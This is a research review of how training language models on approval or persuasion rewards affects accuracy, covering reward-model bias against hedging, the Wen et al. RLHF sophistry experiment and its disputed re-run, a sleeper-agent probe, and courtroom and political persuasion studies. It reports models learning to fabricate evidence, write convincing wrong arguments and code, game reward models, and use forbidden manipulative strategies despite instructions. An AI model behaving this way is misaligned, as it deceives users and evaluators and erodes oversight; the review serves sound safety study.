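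The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, had similar difficulties. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation for 95% of all misconceptions. When this reward model was used to select the best of 4,096 responses written to agree with the user, about three quarters of the selected responses for the hardest misconceptions still endorsed the error. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about a quarter did.

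### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction changed whole texts, whereas Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the effect of the hedge alone. They asked 25 people in the United States about little-known capital cities and offered help from an AI agent. Participants saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the openings that expressed certainty and chose to look the answer up for about 90% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain openings, such as "The answer is…", because a plain statement already sounds confident and adding "I'm certain" makes almost no difference.

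The same asymmetry appears in the datasets used to train an open reward model. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the responses that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% versus 2.72%. Annotators penalised hedging without rewarding expressions of certainty. This need not contradict Hosking and colleagues, since a text can be assertive without saying that it is certain.

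The reward model penalized hedges much more than the annotators did. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If its scores follow the formula from InstructGPT, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies a predicted 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain one. In the datasets, annotators chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model on openings without an answer, which were probably unlike its training data, so the gap may be smaller for complete responses.

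Penalising hedges can be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A person who knows nothing about the subject would do better by preferring the emphatic answers, even though nearly half of them were wrong.

Caution may also have little effect on ratings as long as the response still answers the question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated responses to their own prompts from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, phrases of caution made practically no difference to the rating (0.05 points for a typical increase, with a standard error of 0.16). Refusals and disclaimers, such as a reminder that the writer is an AI, lowered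 the rating by 2.14 points, and greater length raised it by 5.56.

Longer responses also seemed more factual to readers. Participants cared about accuracy: in a survey beforehand, they rated the importance of factual, informative responses at 88.7 out of 100. But nobody checked whether the responses were correct, and longer ones may have contained more useful facts. The results are also correlations, so adding words to a response might not raise its rating as much as they suggest.

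Tone is a useful guide to correctness only if it reflects how sure the model is. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using political statements that professional fact-checkers had assessed. GPT-4 judged whether each statement was true, explained its verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers adjusted to match its accuracy. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive the explanations were. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3.

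In a survey of 467 Americans, the correlation between the model's certainty and the assertiveness people perceived was even lower, at 0.145. This was partly because the survey included explanations that Ghafouri and colleagues had deliberately made more or less assertive, regardless of the model's certainty. They measured how assertive people found the explanations, not whether people believed them.

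### When expressions of doubt help

Expressing doubt can help people decide whether to rely on an answer, but only if the doubt is attached to the answers that are likely to be wrong. In other rounds of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed participants Marvin's full answers, half of which were wrong, and told them after each decision whether the answer had been right. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants came to rely on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones after about 20 questions.

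A different group met a Marvin who was emphatic about five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They relied on such answers 73% of the time. Even after the signals became reliable, they made the right choice only 86% of the time, while a group that had met a needlessly doubtful Marvin recovered to 98%. Overconfidence therefore had a lasting effect on the choices of people who had discovered it. They also relied on hedged answers more often than a separate control group did (9% versus 3%), so they had not simply become more careful. Each group had only 25 people, and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing fifth to exclude careless participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

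Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied doubt in a task where people can't easily see mistakes. A person describes which pieces of a puzzle belong where, and an AI system chooses among 24 similar pieces and places them. The study had 210 people view recorded exchanges from the describer's side and judge whether the AI system had chosen the right piece. When they saw only the system's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all.

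People distinguished right placements from wrong ones much better when the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements. They accepted 74% of the right placements and 36% of the wrong ones, a difference of 38 points. But this is a best case, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges there. In another version, they put hedges where the model's own estimates were most uncertain, but those estimates predicted errors little better than chance. People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

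People therefore seem able to use doubt well when it reliably marks errors and they can learn this from experience. Crowdworkers who rate outputs for training usually lack that experience. They may see thousands of answers without finding out which were right, so they can't learn whose confidence to trust. They can still penalise a hedge for making an answer less satisfying. Asking them to check specific claims, and giving them time and sources to do it, should help more than asking them to value accuracy, which most people already say they do.

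Helping people make better decisions can also lower approval. Suppose that half of the placements in the puzzle task are right and that people who see the original messages accept right and wrong placements equally often. The approval rate is then 78%, and people judge 50% of the placements correctly. With the precise descriptions and well-placed hedges, they judge 69% correctly, but the approval rate falls to 55%. Training on approval alone would therefore reward a model for dropping the hedges.

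## The experiment with human judges, and its disputed re-run

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval produces convincing errors. They trained a model, showed people its outputs from before and after training, and compared their verdicts with the correct answers. People approved far more of the wrong answers after training. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2025. A later review of the code found that, in one of the two tasks, the model had rarely received enough information to work out the right answer. This changes what the result means, in different ways for the two tasks.

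### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories and articles that are typically several thousand words long. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of programming exercises that come with tests. Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The models first learned from examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming, and then went through reinforcement learning.

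Wen and colleagues used three training rewards:

- For the reading task, a task-specific reward model learned from QuALITY to score an answer and its argument by whether the answer was right.
- Also for the reading task, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons of the kind that visitors make on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, there was no reward model. A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, much as a hurried person might try only a couple of simple cases.

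People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. After a trial round they kept 35, dropping people with low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10. This selection should have made the judges harder to fool than typical crowdworkers.

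The judges had three minutes for each reading question, with the full story on the screen, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had produced each output, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

Each comparison covered 250 questions. On 200 of them, training had not changed whether the output was right, and half of these outputs were right and half wrong. On the other 50, training had turned a right output into a wrong one or the reverse. Wen and colleagues then weighted the results to match how common each kind of question was.

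### Approval rose and correctness did not

In all three comparisons the approval rate went up.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | False-approval rate before | False-approval rate after | Change in false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
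| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward model, for instance, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

Wen and colleagues write that the false-approval rate "increases by 24.1%", but the figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, judges approved wrong answers about 59% more often. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, and are based on only about 100 wrong outputs per comparison. The two reading comparisons began with the same model, yet their starting rates differ by nearly 6 points, presumably because they used different questions. The increases are well above this gap, which is a rough indication of the noise.

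Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible judges could have produced the result, by comparing each judge's error rate on outputs from before and after training. The rate rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in the programming task. If training had made no difference on average, the probabilities of increases at least this large would have been 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest because that task had only ten judges, and it only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

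The rising error rates also suggest that the judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve any answer. About half the answers in the reading task were right, so a greater willingness to approve any answer would have left the error rate there unchanged.

The judges worked at least as hard when checking the trained model. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the other version's) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

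After the model was trained, more judges in the reading task said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. In the programming task, most of the additional false approvals came at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the judges' explanations to see what had changed. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The original model defended the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, with general reasoning about costs. The trained model defended the same answer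 with what looked like quotations from the text, including figures for the billions that open access would add to national economies. A judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The trained model's arguments also usually defended the same answer throughout. The original model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave judges an easy reason to reject it. The trained model's logical errors were less obvious too, such as a step in a chain of "since" clauses that didn't follow from the one before.

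Some of these changes would be improvements in other circumstances, since a model that argues consistently for right answers is useful. But a muddled argument had been a warning sign that an answer might be wrong. Training made the arguments for wrong answers less muddled without making wrong answers less common, so judges lost one of their ways of finding them.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a judge had written, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. This happened even when the trained model's program was worse overall. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the judge tried.

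Training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which probably explains much of this. A person with ten minutes is likely to write easy tests too. The judges' tests weren't used in training, but the model could still learn to pass them if they resembled the tests that were.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Its wrong programs had more complex branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers use to organise their code. Judges who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, which the model was good at passing. The model was also less likely to make conspicuous mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, which judges often looked for first.

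### Training on true correctness

If the imperfect reward caused these changes, a perfect one should not produce them. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a control experiment that rewarded the model only for correct answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose the correct answer, and in the programming task, its program had to pass every APPS test. Judges then evaluated 160 of the 250 questions.

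Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate increased much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, the model wasn't rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were often unconvincing and many judges chose "not sure". Approval therefore understated the model's progress, whereas in the main experiment it had suggested progress that wasn't there. In the programming task, judges became more confident and their confidence matched the results better.

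The control suggests that reinforcement learning probably doesn't produce convincing errors under every reward. It provides little evidence about the choice between a poor human evaluator and a better one. That choice is more practical, because developers who could reward correctness directly would not need human approval.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues present their result as a case of unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, for which there had been little evidence. Earlier work had mostly studied intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading through its instructions, training examples or a reward designed for the purpose. Such experiments can show what a misleading model would look like and whether a safeguard would detect it, but they can't show that ordinary training would create one.

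The distinction also matters for detection. A probe is a small classifier used to detect signs of a behaviour in a model's internal calculations. A "sleeper agent" is a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it receives a certain signal. In earlier work, a probe identified flawed programs from a sleeper agent with a score of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted the method and tried many settings. Their probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but was barely better than guessing on their own trained model.

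They conclude that safeguards tested on intended sophistry may fail on the unintended kind. The warning is sensible, but the probe may have failed for another reason. A sleeper agent is trained to switch between good and bad behaviour, which gives the probe a difference to detect. A small model that writes a wrong program because the problem is too hard may have no internal sign that the program is wrong. In that case, the probe's failure is better evidence that the model could not recognise its error than that it was deceiving in a subtler way.

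The dispute centred on whether the experiment studied unintended sophistry. Wen and colleagues describe their training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". If the pipeline was unusual in a way that favoured misleading answers, the experiment was closer to a study of deliberate sophistry, whatever its designers intended.

### Missing text in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They admired the experiment and originally wanted to extend it to feedback from AI models, so they first re-ran its code. They published their findings on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and ICLR included a version among its 2026 blog posts.

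At first, the re-run with the general reward model reproduced the original result. The reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released chose "B" in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the length of the input. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), or only a few hundred words. Some cutting was unavoidable because the model, Llama 2, could take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was 8.5 times lower.

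To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full story, the cut version and the question, and asked whether the cut version was enough to establish the right answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of them correctly, respectively, so it was a fairly reliable judge. However, the prompt asked whether the cut version settled the matter "unambiguously". This is a strict test, and a model might still do a little better than chance on some of the questions whose cut versions failed it.

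The reward models received even less information: the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it had little besides plausibility to predict correctness from, and no way to distinguish a made-up quotation from a genuine one.

Because of these faults, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't reliably recognise one, so the model's one promising way to earn more reward was to write better arguments. Chandna and colleagues consider both faults major bugs, since developers would normally make sure that the model and its evaluator had the information they needed. They expect both to have made the measured effect larger.

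The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected about 35% of them according to the review's summary and about 30% according to its detailed account. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write dense code to stay within the limit and complicated code to cover requirements it might be missing, either of which would make its programs harder to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat the programming experiment.

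### The re-run with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading task and trained again, using the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that accepts much longer inputs. They also used new prompts that had the model reason before answering, instead of answering first and then justifying the answer.

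This time accuracy rose along with the reward, to a little over 70%, and the model stopped giving the same letter every time. On this task, with this reward model, training on a proxy for human preference made the model more accurate.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed near chance, so access to the full story clearly made a large difference. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

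| Story text | Model and prompts | Accuracy before and after training | Reward up and accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Original | about 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Full | New | 49% to 72%, or 36% to 70% | No |
| Cut | New | Near 50% after training | No |
| Full | Original | Not run | Unknown |

The last row is missing partly because Llama 2 can't accept the longer stories, and its absence makes the result harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. If so, cutting the stories again should have brought it back. It didn't, so the new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and no run separated the two. They reply that either explanation would count against the original result, because a finding that disappears with a newer model or slightly more realistic prompts isn't very robust.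 That is a fair point, but it is a different claim from saying that the cuts caused the reward hacking.

Much also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues look for reward rising while accuracy falls, but a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance is also reward hacking in the usual sense. Their note on the reward scale implies that reward rose in every run. If so, the run with the cuts restored still gained reward without producing more correct answers, which is what matters here. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, so it differs little from no change.

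Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts describe an external checker that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. They instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations and to give its highest scores to arguments that are correct and support the correct answer. Invented quotations had been one of the main ways the original model misled people, so the checker could have discouraged this behaviour. The re-run therefore tested an evaluator that was considerably better informed than the original would have been with only the missing text restored.

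The review is also inconsistent about the model's accuracy before training. One passage has accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, while a footnote gives 49% before training and 72% after. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the 36% figure probably includes outputs that never reached an answer. Chandna and colleagues mention that early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before finishing. If the lower figure is right, part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required format. But that can't explain an accuracy of 70%, because a model that finished every answer and guessed would get only about half right.

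Most importantly, no human judges took part in the re-run. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to mislead people, so without reward hacking there is little reason to expect it to mislead judges. But training can make a model more accurate while also making its remaining errors more convincing. The model still got 30% of answers wrong, and the prompts had asked it for an assertive tone and persuasive arguments. Nobody knows how often people would have approved its wrong answers before and after training.

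In the worst case, the remaining errors would have become just as convincing as in the original experiment. Suppose also that judges approved 80% of right answers throughout, which is an invented figure. At 50% accuracy and a false-approval rate of 41%, about 34% of approved answers would be wrong. At 70% accuracy and a false-approval rate of 65%, about 26% would be wrong. People who relied on approved answers would be better off, although they would find it harder to spot the remaining errors.

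The re-run covered one of the three comparisons. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and Chandna and colleagues cite their limited academic budget as a reason for not doing more. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model. It had also lacked the stories, and they see no reason why it wouldn't have the same problem.

### The reply on realism and intention

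Wen and colleagues answered in a statement that accompanied the LessWrong version of the review. They don't deny that the stories were cut or that the reward models worked without them, but they disagree with the review about whether this was unrealistic and whether it made the deception intentional.

They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to learn what happens when supervision is flawed. They describe the trained model as a "model organism", a system that researchers give a suspected problem so that they can study it. But they never instructed the model to mislead anyone, trained it on misleading examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that training with an exploitable reward isn't automatically an attempt to produce misbehaviour, because otherwise almost any training on human preferences would count as one. They also stress the distance between the flawed reward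 and the people the model eventually misled.

On realism, they point out that popular software for reinforcement learning also cuts long inputs. They say the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others still face this limit. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they cite earlier experiments in which the judge had less information than the AI system.

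The argument about intention is reasonable but limited. Wen and colleagues clearly didn't set out to reward lies, and they concede that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may draw the line in different places. But for a developer, the motive matters less than whether the same conditions would arise in ordinary training. Calling the model an organism bred for study also fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on how standard its methods were.

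The argument about realism is weaker. A person with three minutes can't read several thousand words, but can search for a quotation, read the passage around it and reject an argument that has no basis in the text. The reward model could do none of this, so it was a worse judge than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues note that in one of the experiments the reply cites, judges who lacked the full story had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two AI systems. That precedent also concerns only the evaluator, so it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack most of the story too.

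The paper doesn't address the review's criticism. Its limitations section mentions the small number of tasks, the similar abilities of the judges and the simple right-or-wrong verdicts, but not the missing text. A table in the appendix doesn't list the story among the inputs to the task-specific reward model. But it doesn't list the story for the model being trained either, and that model did receive part of it, so readers could not have learned from the table that the reward model worked without the story.

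### What remains of the reading result

Neither side disputes the human verdicts. The judges had the story in front of them and tried as hard as before, but they approved many more wrong answers. So the reading experiment still shows that a model can learn to write arguments that mislead people who could check them against the text. It can learn this from a reward model that does no such checking. This was the uncertain step in the theory, and the review gives no reason to doubt that it happened here.

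The other half of the result, that correctness failed to improve, now means much less. The approval rate can rise because more answers are right or because evaluators catch fewer of the wrong ones. With most of the story missing, the model had little chance of getting more answers right, and a reward model without the story could hardly have scored those answers higher, so the model could improve almost nothing but its arguments. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model would become more correct or just more convincing if it could do either.

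The control experiment complicates this slightly, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, it rose in the reading task as well. If they used the same cut stories, the model could learn to be right somewhat more often, perhaps from the minority of questions the opening of the story answered or from clues in the answer options. The reward models' lack of information would then have been a larger obstacle than the model's own. Chandna and colleagues don't discuss the control, which would be worth repeating with the full stories.

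The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of where the extra approvals came from. With the task-specific reward model, the false-approval rate rose by 24.1 points. If half the answers were wrong, that would add about 12 points to the overall approval rate, but it rose by only 6.0. With the general reward model, the same calculation also gives about 12 points, and the actual rise was 9.4. The judges may therefore have approved fewer right answers, which would mean that training made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing but not the arguments for right ones. The estimate is uncertain because the overall approval rate includes questions on which training changed the correctness of the answer, and the judges saw only 50 of those.

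The reading result is most relevant when the model and its evaluator both lack the information that would settle a question. This can happen outside an experiment, for example when someone asks for a forecast or asks about a document that the system has only partly processed. The result is a poor guide to training in which both have the full text. The re-run, in which accuracy rose by at least 20 points, is better evidence for that case. The 24-point figure for false approval isn't a reliable estimate of what RLHF does in general.

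### What remains of the programming result

The programming result is better supported. About 65% to 70% of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit, so the model usually had the information it needed. Its reward also gave it information about correctness, since a program that fails an easy test is certainly wrong. The model could raise approval by being more correct or more convincing, and training still produced incorrect programs that people found harder to detect.

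The approval formula offers a plausible explanation. Chandna and colleagues tested the released starting model for programming and measured an accuracy of 35%, similar to the original figure. With about 65% of the programs wrong, the 18.3-point rise in the false-approval rate would account for about 12 points of the 14.3-point rise in approval. The same reward might have a much smaller effect on a stronger model, because fewer of its programs would be wrong.

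The programming result is still uncertain, because it depends on ten judges and a p-value just under the usual threshold, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a longer limit on program length. That limit may have caused the dense code, but it is a weaker explanation for why wrong programs passed the judges' tests. They may have passed simply because the judges wrote tests like the ones used in the reward. If so, rewarding programs for passing harder and more varied tests could fix much of the problem. The control experiment, in which programs had to pass all the tests, supports this.

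The programming reward also involved no human judgment but came from two automatic tests, so strictly speaking this part of the experiment wasn't RLHF. It is evidence about training against an incomplete check, and about how the resulting errors look to people whose own checks are similarly incomplete. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong that incentive is when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators. That doubt is justified for the reading task, and the programming task can't settle it because its reward involved no annotators.

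## Later experiments that train models to persuade

Wen and colleagues let the model choose its own answer, so it could have won approval by being right more often. In most later experiments, the researchers decide which conclusion the model must argue for, or which product it must sell, and reward it for its effect on an audience. The model can then improve only its argument, and the experiments measure whether its claims stay true as the argument improves.

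### A prosecutor rewarded for moving a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to prosecute historical criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes honesty easier to measure than in an open argument, where an unfamiliar claim may well be true. If the model cites a witness or document that isn't in the case materials, it has made up that evidence.

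The prosecutor was Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, open models from Alibaba with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor presented an argument and the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. Training used 1,121 cases, with another 100 held back for testing. The reward was

reward = juror's final probability − juror's initial probability + 0.1 × format score

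The format score only encourages replies with the required layout. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument was true.

A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to change its mind reluctantly and demand overwhelming, corroborated proof. Both jurors were told that the prosecutor might hold back some of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was true. The prosecutor was told to be honest about what it presented.

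To see how the arguments changed, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as acceptable, such as logical appeal and storytelling, and 11 as misaligned. Some of the misaligned strategies distort the facts by inventing evidence or misreporting the contents of real evidence. Others are coercive, such as dictating what probability the juror should assign or speaking as if on behalf of the court. The model that played the juror also checked each trial for every strategy and listed the fabricated claims.

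After 100 training steps, the 4B model raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. The 8B model's average increase went from 0.37 to the same 0.86, which left the juror at about 0.96 on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per trial grew by more than 25%.

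Some of the fabrications were absurd. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time of the case, which was before 1914. The model's argument to the juror also included the claim that the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90%.

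The 4B model fabricated more after training against the stubborn juror. The audit found false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% after training against the neutral juror. This makes sense if the real evidence is often too weak to satisfy a demanding juror, because the prosecutor can make an invented confession as decisive as necessary. The stubborn juror's higher standard of proof didn't protect it because it couldn't check the evidence.

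After the courtroom training, both models also made substantially more fabricated claims in two tasks outside the training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to change their diet. The 8B model's count more than doubled. The nutrition task is a narrow test because it has only 28 variations on the same five facts.

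Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 trials to find which strategies were correlated with larger shifts in belief, adjusting for case difficulty, model and prompt type. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations, but so did logical appeal and anchoring, an acceptable strategy in which the first piece of information serves as a reference point. So the prosecutor had honest ways to move the juror, but the reward didn't favour them. These are correlations, though, and a prosecutor that argues forcefully may use several of these strategies at once.

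### Deception or failure to notice

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model invents evidence but has some internal representation of the claim as false, and hallucination when the model treats the claim as part of the record. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from before, midway through and after training, and asked models from each stage whether the claims were accurate facts about the case. In one version of the question, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was back in its role as prosecutor, and a judge interrupted the trial to demand a truthful answer.

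Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify, which fits the surveillance video. But models from later in training were worse at identifying any given set of fabrications, and all the models did worse when given the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication comes from a failure to notice that a claim is unsupported.

Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would have produced the same decline. A model that has learned to argue for conviction might also keep arguing when the judge interrupts. The results are consistent with a real loss of the ability to recognize false claims, but they don't rule out these other explanations.

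Wei and colleagues also trained their models to recognise fabrications alongside the persuasion task, using both real and altered evidence so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used nearly the same number of misaligned strategies per trial as they did without this extra training. Failure to notice fabrications is therefore probably not the main cause of them, since a model that recognises a false claim can still make it while it is rewarded for doing so.

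### Instructions, examples and penalties

Instructions had a similar limitation. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. Fine-tuning on 614 trials without misaligned strategies reduced the number further. But when training for belief shift began, the models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies. In some cases, a model listed what was prohibited in its written reasoning and then did it in its argument.

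Wei and colleagues got better results by changing the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. A stubborn juror's belief can shift by at most 0.9, so three such strategies cancel the reward for even the largest shift. The table compares 200 steps of this training with 100 steps of training on belief shift alone.

| Training | Misaligned strategies per trial (4B, 8B) | Belief shift (4B, 8B) |
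|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | up by more than 25% | +76%, +132% |
| Penalty and list of forbidden strategies | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean trials by GPT-5.4-mini | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

The penalty made the models far less manipulative, but they gained much less persuasive power. Good examples recovered some of that power, particularly for the 8B model, probably because they showed effective honest arguments it wouldn't have found by itself. Coercion, such as telling the juror to be 90% sure, fell more than distortion, such as fabricating a fact, which is harder to remove.

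The same auditor imposed the penalty and measured this improvement, so the models might have learned to satisfy it without behaving better. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials, some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring, although reviewing a verdict is easier than reaching one independently. The students reviewed no trials from models trained on belief shift alone, the models whose fabrication increased most.

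### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

Wei and colleagues had no human jurors, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

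One part of the study resembles training on human approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This method, called best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the model that writes the replies.

With two open models from Meta's Llama family, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models, persuasion rose by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. In another test, fine-tuning the Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but hardly changed persuasion.

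Hackenburg and colleagues found larger losses of accuracy when they compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released about seven months apart. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the newer version's instructions emphasised facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that training for approval was responsible.

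False claims may not have been what persuaded people. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim, but the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference after controlling for the total. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will probably get a larger share wrong than one that offers five. In the most persuasive configurations, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

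Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed a Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with ordinary instructions to use facts, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. The reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.3 points each, these extra claims account for only about a seventh of the gain in persuasion.

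In the courtroom experiment, by contrast, false information was among the strategies most closely associated with success. The difference in audience may explain this. A juror who wants decisive proof, and has been told that everything the prosecutor reveals is reliable, has good reason to be persuaded by an invented note. Political opinions seldom depend on a single fact, and people can doubt what they read.

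Political positions also have no agreed right answer, so the study cannot show whether people reached more or fewer correct conclusions. It does show that optimising for persuasion made claims slightly less accurate.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

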